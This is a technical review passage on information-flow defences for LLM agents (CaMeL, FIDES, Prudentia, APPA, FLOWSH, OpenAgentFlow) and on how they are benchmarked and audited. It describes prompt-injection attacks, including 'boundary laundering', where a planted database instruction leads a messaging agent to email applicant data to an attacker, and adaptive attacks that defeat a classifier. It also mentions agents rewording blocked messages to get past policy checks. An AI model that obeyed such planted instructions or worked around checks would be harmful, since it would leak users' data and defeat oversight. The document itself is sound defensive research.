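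Microsoft's Agent Framework instead treats the output of an unlabeled tool as untrusted and public by default. This default is cautious only about integrity, although Microsoft calls it "secure-by-default". If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the framework treats the salaries as public, and no confidentiality limit will stop the agent from posting them. A developer can change the default to private.

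In APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues give such data an "unknown" label. The policy engine keeps a pair (L, X), where L is the join of all the known labels and X is the set of sources whose labels are missing. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is

(L₁ ⊔ L₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The agent can keep reading and drafting while the label is missing. The policy engine needs the label only when a tool's policy depends on it, such as when the agent tries to email the data. The engine then runs a cast, which is a program registered in advance to assign a real label. A cast for a supplier record might look up which department owns the record. If no cast exists or the cast fails, the engine blocks the email.

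Each cast has a limit on how permissive a label it may assign. If the limit for supplier records is "all staff", even a faulty cast cannot label a record public. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that every call that passes a check using casts would also pass if someone had labelled all the tools in advance. The proof assumes that each cast assigns a label at least as strict as the correct one.

| Method | Payroll tool that requires a login | Public weather service |
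|---|---|---|
| Inference from accurate descriptions | Private | Untrusted and public |
| Agent Framework's default | Untrusted and public, so salaries may leak | Untrusted and public |
| APPA's unknown label | Agent cannot send the data out until a cast labels it | Agent cannot send the data out until a cast labels it |

APPA's default protects the payroll data but also stops the agent from emailing a weather forecast. A company that already runs an agent can use the Agent Framework's dry run to find such problems before they interrupt anyone. The dry run tracks labels but blocks nothing, so developers can see which calls would have broken a rule.

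### Labels can vanish between agents

Many systems now have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a system can be insecure even when every agent runs CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data away from the planner.

They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague called Julie a summary of all job applicants over Slack. The orchestrator had one agent for searching a database and another for sending messages. An attacker had placed an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The attack worked like this:

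1. The database agent returned the applicants' details and the planted instruction. Its planner never saw them.
2. The orchestrator had a quarantined model summarise the result. The orchestrator's planner did not see it either.
3. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it to Julie.
4. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the attacker.

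Each agent followed a plan based only on what it considered trusted input. The untrusted label disappeared when one agent's output became the next agent's instructions, a failure that Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They also prove that in any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan. The proof assumes only that a user can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool, which may itself be an agent.

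Multi-CaMeL separates the instruction from the data. A parent agent sends its child a plain-language message and a set of named variables, and the child's planner reads only the message. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. It also keeps each variable's labels when the variable moves between agents, so the child can apply the same policies to it.

The researchers divided the tools in the AgentDojo benchmark among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

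| Successful attacks | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. The 0.2% figure probably understates the danger, because the attacks came from a single-agent benchmark and were not designed to cross between agents. The demonstration and the proof are stronger evidence than the averages.

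On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by only another 3.2. Some tasks failed because a child agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or machine instead. The parent agent had written its program in advance and didn't detect the substitution.

Peters-Gill and colleagues cover only systems in which each agent has one parent. Agents that share a memory or send each other messages freely would need further rules. Multi-CaMeL also inherits CaMeL's failure to label a variable that depends on a branch not taken, so untrusted data might still get into a message. Untrusted data can also determine which of the plan's existing steps run, even when it can't add new ones.

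Multi-CaMeL requires every agent to run the same kind of interpreter. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead puts one shared check in front of agents built in different ways. In the paper's example, payroll data reaches a customer even though no agent does anything unusual on its own. An accounting agent reads the data, a finance agent puts some of it into a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to the customer.

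OpenAgentFlow converts each proposed action, whether a click on a screen or a tool call, into a common record of who is acting, on what and with which data. It stores sensitive values that any agent has read during the session. When another agent tries to send text, the system compares it with those values. It ignores agents' statements about where the data came from, since a manipulated agent could give a false source.

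This is closer to a filter with a memory than to flow control, because no label travels with the data. If the finance agent writes that salaries rose by a fifth, the filter may find no payroll figure in the report to match. On 300 test cases written by the researchers, OpenAgentFlow blocked 95.35% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 7.81% of the harmless actions. Many of its errors involved disguised values or harmless numbers that looked like protected ones.

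In a larger test based on AgentDojo, OpenAgentFlow caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and interfered with 1.96% of safe ones. It sent 41% of the actions, including nearly all of the unsafe ones, to a language model for a final decision, so the result depends heavily on that model's judgement. OpenAgentFlow also checks only the actions that pass through it, so a company still has to connect every agent's tools to it.

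### Who maintains the trusted parts

Each of these additions becomes part of the trusted computing base. For APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues include the policy engine, the tools' declared properties, the people or programs that grant exceptions, and the programs that clean or relabel data. They exclude the model and anything that outside tools return. GitHub's list for Agentic Workflows includes lower-level components, such as the hardware and the operating system's kernel, along with the container software that isolates the agent, the firewall, the MCP gateway, configuration files and access tokens.

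Different organisations maintain these parts:

| Part | Who usually maintains it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on data | The developers of each tool or gateway | A search result that includes private issues gets a public label |
| Policy engine and gateway | The agent platform's developers | A command-line program bypasses the gateway |
| Sandbox and kernel | The platform's and operating system's developers | A program escapes the sandbox |
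| Policies and reader lists | The company's administrators | A former contractor can still read a document |
| Casts and redaction programs | Whoever registers them for the company | A cast labels salaries as readable by all staff |

The policy engine may be the easiest part to get right. In GitHub's version, it only compares sets of tags, regardless of what they mean. The software that assigns the tags has to account for how GitHub works, so a company that adds another service needs new labelling software for it. That software must also be updated as the service changes. A proof about the policy engine doesn't cover this work, and no single organisation is responsible for all of it.

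### What developers can use

As of June 2026, flow control in GitHub Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, was an experimental feature that users had to turn on. It maintained a context label and enforced policies for selected tools on the GitHub MCP server, but did not support other MCP servers. In August, GitHub's documentation still described permission prompts as "a key safety mechanism" for the command-line agent. The GitHub MCP server attaches labels only if its user requests them. According to Go's package index, the labelling package is not in the latest version of the server's code, though GitHub may have moved it.

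Microsoft's Agent Framework includes more of the components: labels, hidden variables, a quarantined model, policies and a log of blocked calls. In June it was also experimental and available only in Python, with a .NET version still to come. Kim and colleagues' November experiments used Microsoft's labelling gateway with a research agent built with Copilot's developer kit, not with Copilot CLI.

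GitHub offers simpler restrictions that don't need the experimental flow engine. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added a "Lockdown mode" to its MCP server. In public repositories, this mode limits content from untrusted contributors. Agentic Workflows filters what agents read and restricts what they write, though its secrecy labels still don't block anything.

Kim and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents rely on approval requests and sandboxes with fixed lists of permitted files and websites. Such a list restricts which sources an agent can read and which sinks it can send data to, but it can't make permission to use a sink depend on what the agent has read. If a website is on the list, the agent may send it either a public search term or a secret key.

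## How many attacks are stopped, and how much work is lost?

In published tests, agents whose tool calls had to pass flow rules let through almost no attacks. The rules also made agents fail tasks they could otherwise complete, from almost none to more than half of them, depending on the tasks, the model and whether a person could approve exceptions. Both results depend heavily on the set-up, because the researchers usually chose the labels and policies, and sometimes wrote the tasks and attacks too.

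### The tests

Most of the figures come from AgentDojo, which pairs ordinary user tasks in four simulated settings with attackers' goals. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, reports 949 pairs in version 1.2.1, of which 560 involve office work. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the attacker's text is placed where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated setting to see whether money moved or an email went out, so no language model has to judge the result.

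WASP tests agents that use a web browser, on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The user asks the agent to upvote or comment on a post, and a post or issue on the site contains the attacker's instructions. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks for agents that work in a command shell. It includes no attacks, so it can measure only how much work is lost when a defence is added.

The basic measures are the share of user tasks completed and the share of attacks that succeed. A single run can count towards both, for example if an agent sends the summary the user wanted and also leaks the mailbox.

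Kolluri and colleagues added two measures of how much an agent relies on people. Let vᵢ be the number of tool calls in task i that the policy cannot clear and a person must therefore approve. For n tasks,

approval load = the sum of vᵢ over all completed tasks

completion at k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks and completes three, which need 0, 1 and 5 approvals. Its approval load is the total, 6. Its completion rate is 25% if no approvals are allowed, 50% if each task is allowed at most one, and 75% if there is no limit.

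The approval load leaves out failed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues found that in most failed runs the agent kept retrying blocked actions, and they assume that a user would notice and stop the agent. As a result, an agent that completes fewer tasks can have a lower approval load.

### FIDES with GPT-4o and o1

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, which hides untrusted tool results from the planner. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which are now old models. The attacker in their tests knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions for calling them.

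With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 real injections succeeded against an ordinary agent loop and 21 against FIDES. A simple defence that asks the model at the start to discard any tools it won't need did about as well as FIDES, letting through 20. Without the checks, the FIDES planner could still open a hidden text and obey it. Once the researchers enforced policies, no real injection succeeded against either system, so the checks account for that result. Hiding data lets the agent finish more work under those checks.

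The table gives the share of tasks completed when there are no attacks. Its last column adds up the tasks in Costa and colleagues' classification that need no decision based on untrusted data. A perfect model should be able to complete these tasks under their policies.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, ordinary loop with policies | GPT-4o, FIDES with policies | o1, no checks | o1, FIDES with policies | FIDES with a perfect model |
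|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Travel is the exception. Many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks, so the ordinary loop completes as many tasks with the policies as without them. With FIDES, GPT-4o often mishandled the variables passed to it.

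Averaged over the four settings, the completion rate of FIDES with policies is 34 percentage points lower than the unchecked agent's for GPT-4o and 23 points lower for o1. These comparisons make the unchecked agent look better than it should, because attacks also disrupt its legitimate work. In Slack with GPT-4o, attacks reduced the unchecked agent's completion rate from 93.3% to 67.6%, and that of FIDES with policies from 47.6% to 41.9%.

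### Why the zeros follow partly from the set-up

AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. For instance, if any attack arrived in an email body, they marked every email body as untrusted. No attack in the benchmark could then arrive in a field marked trusted. This fairly tests whether a policy engine works when its labels are right. But it doesn't measure how often a company would mislabel its data, which it has to label before it knows where attacks will come from.

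The researchers also decided which successes to count. AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues inspected the successes recorded for all their agents and discounted some for these reasons:

- **The attack failed but the benchmark counted it.** One check looks only for a request to invite someone to Slack, even if the policy engine blocks the invitation.
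- **The policy allowed the action.** One attack creates a calendar event with no participants, which leaks nothing.
- **The attack changed only the text.** One makes the agent tell the user that a certain hotel is gorgeous and worth a visit.

The first correction is clearly right. The others are reasonable for measuring whether the system enforced its policy. But the third outcome would still satisfy a dishonest hotel owner, so "no successful attacks" means only that no attack broke the policy. Some attacks may still have misled the user.

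Kolluri and colleagues state that, by design, no attack on AgentDojo can succeed if policies are strict and a person stops any harmful call that reaches them. They didn't count attacks on the benchmark.

Many newer models ignore AgentDojo's standard attacks without any defence, so a defence tested on them with these attacks would show no successful attacks even if it did nothing. Kravchenko and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna unprotected through 160 office tasks and 60 further trials with five families of attack, and it never complied with an attack. GPT-4o had complied 31% of the time.

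A model can also avoid attacks by doing very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the model often put off financial actions because the user's request lacked detail. The researchers had to tell it to act without asking for clarification. *SPA* reports how many runs stop before the plan starts, for instance because the flow check rejected it, so that readers don't mistake inaction for resistance to attacks.

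A model that resists standard attacks can still be vulnerable to others. Ma and colleagues found that the standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against an unprotected DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The classifier PIGuard reduced this to zero, but attacks generated to get past the defence succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% in banking.

### Prudentia and the dispute over the cost

In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues argued that earlier studies had overstated how much work is lost to flow control. Those studies gave the defended agent no help, so a blocked call stayed blocked. They compared it with an unprotected agent whose every action went through. Many real products ask a person before taking consequential actions, so in those products the unprotected agent could achieve its score only if a person approved every request. The studies therefore compared a defended agent working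 entirely on its own with an unprotected agent that had unlimited human oversight.

Their results for GPT-5, which include their own agent Prudentia, show how much this matters.

| Agent (GPT-5, AgentDojo) | Completed with no approvals | At most one per task | No limit | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary loop with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
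| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Under the older method, FIDES appears to lower task completion by 15 percentage points, because it completes 57.1% of tasks without approvals while the ordinary agent completes 72.3% with unlimited approvals. When neither may ask for approval, FIDES's completion rate is 22 points higher. Prudentia without approvals does about as well as the ordinary agent with unlimited approvals.

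Whether flow control saves work depends on what a company would do without it. If the company would have people approve each consequential call, Kolluri and colleagues are right that it does. But the company might instead let the agent run unattended behind a classifier, much as Anthropic's coding agent now does by default. That also requires few approvals, so tasks lost to flow rules count against flow control. Kolluri and colleagues left classifiers and similar defences out of their tests because such defences offer no guarantees. But classifiers can lose tasks too. In Ma and colleagues' test, PIGuard cut the share of harmless tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

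Prudentia's advantage over FIDES varies a lot by model. The reported figure of up to 1.9 times fewer approvals comes from o4-mini, where the approval load fell from 36.8 to 19.2. With GPT-5, the load fell by a factor of more than five. With GPT-4o, it rose from 7.8 to 23.8, and Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%). GPT-4o, an older model, apparently couldn't make good use of the extra information and tools.

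The measure also gives every request to the user the same weight. An endorsement counts as one intervention even though it can authorise many later actions, so a lower load doesn't necessarily mean that the user has accepted less risk.

Planning around the policy also takes extra computation. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 0.4 to 1.1 US cents for the ordinary loop with labels, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia, depending on the setting. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

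### Browser agents

On WASP, Prudentia blocked every attack with all four models tested (GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini) and never needed an approval. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of the GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of the Reddit cases. The ordinary agent also needed between one and four approvals per task. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks in every comparison, because injected text often confused the ordinary agent.

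WASP is a favourable test for this design because an agent can upvote a post or add a comment without reading what users have written, so Prudentia could leave all user-written text hidden. An agent asked to choose a product based on its reviews would need information from those reviews.

Zverev, Kim and Trampert (2026), in *SPIDES*, built a broader test with 28 interlinked websites. Their system checks each click, keystroke and page visit against labels on individual parts of the page. No attack succeeded, which they attribute to the design, and the agent still completed a high share of tasks. The test sites came with correct labels for every element, which the open web lacks, so an agent there would need another way to tell a shop's own text from a customer's review.

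### LLMbda: what the plan stops and what the labels stop

Garby and colleagues (2026) tested Randori, their agent written in the LLMbda language, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They paired 16 user tasks with nine attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times on each of three models, GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. The attack succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs, both with GPT-5.2 and the same rewritten payment file.

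They found that in 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never include. For example, an agent that only summarises recent transactions has no step that sends money, so it can't carry out a planted request for a transfer. Writing the plan before reading any untrusted data usually defeats these attacks without any label check. Only the other 47 pairs really test the labels, so the more informative result is that attacks succeeded in two of the 423 runs on those pairs.

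Runs of CaMeL, which also writes its plan first, support this. Five attacks succeeded in the 622 attacked runs that finished with its policy checks off, and none succeeded in the 588 that finished with them on. The measured security gain was small, but the checks cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. The security gain would probably be larger against attacks designed to exploit steps already in the plan.

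With its label checks on, Randori completed 75% of the unattacked tasks with GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.7-plus, and 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to endorse data, completion fell to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. There were only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 points either way, and small differences between these systems mean little.

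The same caution applies to perfect security scores. Garby and colleagues calculate that a system that stops every attack in 47 pairs could still have a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%, at the 95% confidence level.

Several systems fail on the same few cases. Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original tests. In one, the agent made a payment specified in a file. In the other, it quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's recommendation. The same kind of quotation caused the only failure in 1,926 trials of TACIT, a system that restricts agents through the types of a programming language. In both cases the user wants the agent to use the untrusted text, either to decide the payment or to report what the reviews say, so a flow rule can stop the attack only by refusing the task or withholding the text.

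### APPA on tests partly of its makers' own

APPA reads untrusted data in temporary branches to keep the agent's context clean for later steps. Kravchenko and colleagues (July 2026) tested it with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They avoided AgentDojo, partly because current models resist its attacks and partly because most of its tasks end soon after the agent reads the untrusted data, leaving few or no later steps that could benefit from a clean context.

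The evaluation used AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves. Half the runs included instructions that encouraged the model to take shortcuts and follow commands found in the data, so that the attacks would have some effect. With these instructions, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 40% to 69.2% of the time on AgentThreatBench.

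No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA's protection on. In those runs, agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks on AgentThreatBench and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp. Without protection, completion on AgentThreatBench was 14 to 28 percentage points higher. Some of that gap comes from the scoring. Three tasks often failed because a correct answer lacked the exact phrase the benchmark requires. On Bench-Corp, APPA lowered completion by at most five points, but its developers designed those scenarios to exercise its features.

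They also tested the system without some of those features. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches, and to 35% without the tool for carrying out a suggested remedy after a block. No attacks succeeded in either case, so blocking was enough for security, and the removed features helped the agent finish more tasks.

Two configurations of FIDES did much worse on Bench-Corp, with attack success rates of 26% to 35%. This doesn't contradict the rate of zero that Costa and colleagues reported. The tests counted any breach of Bench-Corp's rules as a successful attack, but the policies that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote for FIDES didn't include the rules about the exact recipient or about releasing a code only once. The difference in results is therefore due more to the policies than to the two systems.

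The 1,320 runs also repeat only 44 task designs. If every run were independent, finding no successful attacks would put the true attack success rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. Counting each design only once raises that limit to about 7%.

### FLOWSH and a worst-case attacker

In the most recent study (November 2026), Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH, their label-tracking shell, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. They used Terminal-Bench and wrote 19 attacks and 17 knowledge tasks, such as sorting bug reports or planning a week from chat messages.

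The test assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes as soon as the attacker's text reaches it. A result of zero successful attacks therefore can't be due to the model happening to ignore the attack.

Each defence ran twice, once with an ideal approver and once with no approver. The ideal approver refused every call the attack had influenced and allowed the rest. In the table, "naive flow control" labels all shell output as secret and untrusted, and asks for approval before every command.

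| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed, with / without approver | Approvals per completed task | Attacks that succeeded without approver | Terminal-Bench completed, with / without approver | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% / 94.1% | 6.7 | 100% | 77.5% / 77.9% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% / 76.5% | 5.7 | 7.7% | 64.4% / 64.8% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% / 47.1% | 0 | 0% | 1.9% / 2.2% | 0 |
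| Naive flow control | 60.8% / 35.3% | 1.8 | 0% | 67.8% / 21.3% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% / 58.8% | 1.2 | 0% | 67.8% / 61.8% | 0.4 |

With an approver, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed knowledge task than the permissive sandbox and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. It also completed 7.9 percentage points fewer of the knowledge tasks and 9.7 points fewer of the Terminal-Bench tasks. The approval ratios depend on how Kolluri and colleagues count approvals. A permissive sandbox normally requires none, but it can't guarantee that any call is safe, so they count one approval for each call that might be unsafe.

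When there is nobody to ask, much more work is lost. FLOWSH's completion rate on knowledge tasks was 35.3 percentage points lower than the permissive sandbox's, but the permissive sandbox let every attack through. Whether the protection is worth the lost work depends on what the agent can access.

The approver in the first setting never makes a mistake. In the experiment that Anthropic commissioned, only about one tester in seven refused a dangerous command, so real users would let some attacks through. FLOWSH should make their job easier, since in 39 of 45 attacked runs its first request was about the attack. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether it helps people make better decisions.

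Engineers could fix some of the causes of lost work. FLOWSH failed 86 of its 267 Terminal-Bench runs with an approver. For 44 of these, every run of the same task in the permissive sandbox also failed. Another 21 needed a program to keep running between commands, which FLOWSH doesn't allow. FLOWSH also slows the agent down. A shell call took 0.4 to 1 second instead of less than 0.1, and completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens (the units of text that AI providers charge for).

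### Do better models close the gap?

Better models have closed much of the gap when the system lets them avoid the labels' restrictions by passing data along without reading it. Without approvals, Prudentia completed 42.5% of AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o, about 59% with o3-mini and o4-mini, and 72.7% with GPT-5. Stronger models are better at passing data along unread, but the ordinary loop with labels shows them everything, so it improved only from 38.4% with GPT-4o to 43.4% with GPT-5.

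Other losses come from the policy, and a better model can't recover them. In banking, the ordinary loop with policies completed 37.5% of tasks with both GPT-4o and o1. CaMeL with its policies on also completed 37.5%, with both GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. The two systems differ, so the exact match may be a coincidence, but newer models didn't help much. FIDES with o1 had already completed 56.2%, the rate that Costa and colleagues' classification implies for a perfect model, although a few of its completions may have been lucky guesses.

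In FLOWSH's results with GPT-6.2 Sol, the agent without an approver failed only on tasks that needed both untrusted and confidential data, completing 6 of 27 runs. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, whether or not the data was confidential, and all 6 that used untrusted but public data. With the ideal approver, it completed 21 of the 27 runs that needed both, with about 2.5 approvals each.

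## Does it make safety decisions more transparent?

Attack tests measure whether a safeguard stopped an agent, but after an incident people also want to know why it stopped one action and allowed another. The designers of several flow-control systems claim that their systems make this easier to find out. Microsoft promises "guarantees you can audit", arguing that an attacker can't manipulate the labels and that the policy engine doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Garby and colleagues make every deliberate relaxation an explicit operation in the agent's program, where a reviewer can find it. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that whenever APPA runs a call that fails its check, the log contains a ruling for that exact call.

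Wang and colleagues argue more generally for keeping records of an agent's run, because even a correct answer doesn't show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls were justified.

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A written rule determines whether a tool call may run, and the model's judgement plays no part.
2. The rule's inputs are labels, which the system records.
3. The same inputs always produce the same decision.
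4. Each exception is a separate event in the log.
5. A reviewer can therefore reconstruct why the system allowed or blocked an action.

The first four steps are true of some systems and false of others.

### The record of one blocked comment

In the GitHub attack on Contoso, an agent reads a stranger's public issue and a private repository, then tries to post a public comment. The table compares what a policy engine using the either-condition rule might record with what a classifier that judges only the comment's text might record. The details are illustrative.

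| Field | Flow-control record | Classifier record |
|---|---|---|
| Requested call | Comment on issue 41, with the full text | Comment on issue 41, with the full text |
| Sources read | User's request (T, L); issue 41, by a stranger (U, L); contoso/core (T, H) | None |
| Context label | (U, H) | None |
| Recipients | Everyone | None |
| Rule | Run if the context is trusted or every recipient may read the data | Block if the score is above 0.80 |
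| Working | Context untrusted; public may not read contoso/core | Score 0.91 |
| Result | Blocked | Blocked |
| Override | User asked at 14:03 and refused | None |

A reviewer can repeat the flow-control check by hand and work out what would have changed the result. The rule would have allowed the comment if the context had been trusted, (T, H), or if the agent had read only public data, (U, L). The block therefore depended on both the stranger's issue and the private repository, so the reviewer knows to ask who wrote issue 41 and why the agent needed access to contoso/core.

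The classifier's record shows the reviewer that the text looked risky. The score might reflect the name of a private project or just an odd phrase. The reviewer can change the words and rerun the classifier, but this will only show which words raise the score.

Other safeguards can share some of these advantages. An operator can log an agent's sources whatever safeguard it uses, and a classifier can be configured to give the same text the same score every time. But the logged sources don't show why the classifier gave that score, whereas the flow rule's result follows from the labels on those sources.

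### What a reviewer needs to repeat a decision

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) lists five questions that an auditor must answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. The paper proves that if checking a policy requires a field that is missing from every relevant step in the log, the auditor can't determine whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains.

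One example policy is a flow rule that forbids an agent from contacting an outside network after reading a certain class of data, unless the data has first been sanitised. A complete log of network calls isn't enough to determine whether the agent obeyed this rule if the log doesn't also record the class of data it had read.

A policy engine needs labels to do its job, so it always has them available to record. Other inputs are easier to lose. The decision on a call c has the form

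decision = P(c, ℓ, x)

where P is the version of the policy in force, ℓ the labels, and x anything the engine looked up. In Microsoft's policy for chat channels, x is the current list of members. If someone joins the channel tomorrow, the same message with the same labels may get a different result. The same inputs do give the same decision, but a reviewer can confirm this only if the record includes the member list as it stood at the time.

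GitHub Agentic Workflows has a similar difficulty. A security team can keep central lists of trusted and blocked users, which the system merges with each workflow's own lists when the workflow runs. Suppose a contractor on the trusted list opens an issue, and a maintainer marks it as needing security review. If the workflow treats that mark as a refusal, the mark overrides the contractor's trusted status, and the gateway removes the issue before the agent sees it.

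The gateway logs the server, the tool, the author's login and relationship to the repository, the item's integrity tags, and a reason such as "Resource has lower integrity than agent requires." A reviewer would also need the marks on the issue and the merged lists from that moment to see that the maintainer's mark changed the decision.

The log also has to include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval for the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a successful way around the policy. Under flow control, rewording alone doesn't change a label, so an auditor can look for what did change between the two attempts, such as the recipient, the data or a new exception.

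Garby and colleagues' interpreter can repeat a whole run. It takes the model's replies as an input and, when a run succeeds, returns the replies it used. Someone who has these replies, the program and the starting data can reproduce every decision without calling the model again. This works for Randori because its simulated bank is part of the program. An agent with real tools would also have to record the tools' results.

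None of this helps if someone can quietly edit the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that only accepts new entries, a log whose entries are linked by hashes, and a log with digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. In a linked log, the fingerprint of entry eᵢ also depends on the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing one log entry changes every later fingerprint. A company that controls the whole log could still recompute them all, so an outside auditor needs an earlier copy of a fingerprint, or signatures made with a key the company doesn't hold.

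Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed kept tamper-evident records, and Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of such protection. Delay doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since checking calls before they ran and keeping these records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in Nian and colleagues' tests.

### Wrong labels and rules that are hard to read

A complete and authentic log can still be wrong. If an agent had published private issues under the first version of GitHub's search rule, the log would have shown a permitted call sending public data to public recipients. Microsoft's claim that attackers can't manipulate labels also depends on maintainers keeping their accounts secure, as GitHub Next acknowledges.

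Defenders of flow control can reply that people can inspect written labelling rules before anything goes wrong. A human reviewer found the search error by reading the proposed code, and the developer fixed it before GitHub adopted the code. Records of labels also help after an account takeover, because investigators can search for every decision that relied on the account's comments. They need a log of what agents read to do this, but GitHub's filtering events describe only what the gateway removed.

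In some systems, a model makes part of the decision, which contradicts the first step of the argument. Chen and colleagues divide OpenAgentFlow's checks into four stages. The first two apply fixed rules and match known data, while the last two handle cases that require judging meaning. Each audit record lists the stage, the rule and the evidence, so a reviewer can at least separate fixed decisions from judgements. But an entry recording a model's verdict is no easier to check than a classifier's score. FLOWSEAL's checker returns a single word, so the reviewer has no explanation to examine.

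A fixed rule can also be too long for anyone to understand. Microsoft's chat policy takes about twenty lines. A company with 300 tools and a policy of that length for each would have 6,000 lines, plus the code that labels each tool's results. A person reviewing a single call has to read only the policy for that tool, but finding out whether payroll data can ever leave the company requires considering all the policies together, because data may pass through several tools on the way out.

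The rules for carrying labels from one value to the next matter just as much. Garby and colleagues object that CaMeL's rules are, in effect, defined by its Python code, which is hard to audit. CaMeL can miss a secret when the program skips a branch. A reviewer who then checked the resulting email against the recorded labels would see a variable labeled public and a correctly applied policy, and would miss the leak.

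### Why the model asked

If an agent searches a mailbox and reads forty emails, its record lists all forty, even if only one influenced it. The list accurately records the basis for the policy engine's decision, because the rule uses the labels of everything the model has read. But it shows only which emails might have influenced the model, not which ones did. That can still be valuable, since the list should include the email that misled the agent if the tracking was complete.

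Wang and colleagues suggest marking the link between a source and a claim only as a "candidate" when content may have flowed from one to the other but nothing shows that the source supports the claim. Tools such as NeuroTaint can help investigators narrow the list of possible sources, but their estimates can be wrong, so it would be safer to store those estimates apart from the labels that determined the decision.

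An agent's action often doesn't show which sources it relied on either. Liao and colleagues found that when untrusted information merely supported other evidence, replacing its source with a trusted one changed the agent's action in only 1.7% of cases. An agent can therefore take the correct action while relying partly on evidence it wasn't permitted to use. They propose judging each source separately for each tool and each argument, since a document may be an appropriate basis for one part of an action but not another.

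The record also doesn't show why the model requested the call. Contoso's record would look the same whether the agent had obeyed the stranger's hidden instruction or had decided on its own that quoting private code would be helpful. The policy engine blocks the call in either case, which is a strength of flow control. But the company would want to respond differently, perhaps by banning the stranger in the first case and rewriting the agent's instructions in the second.

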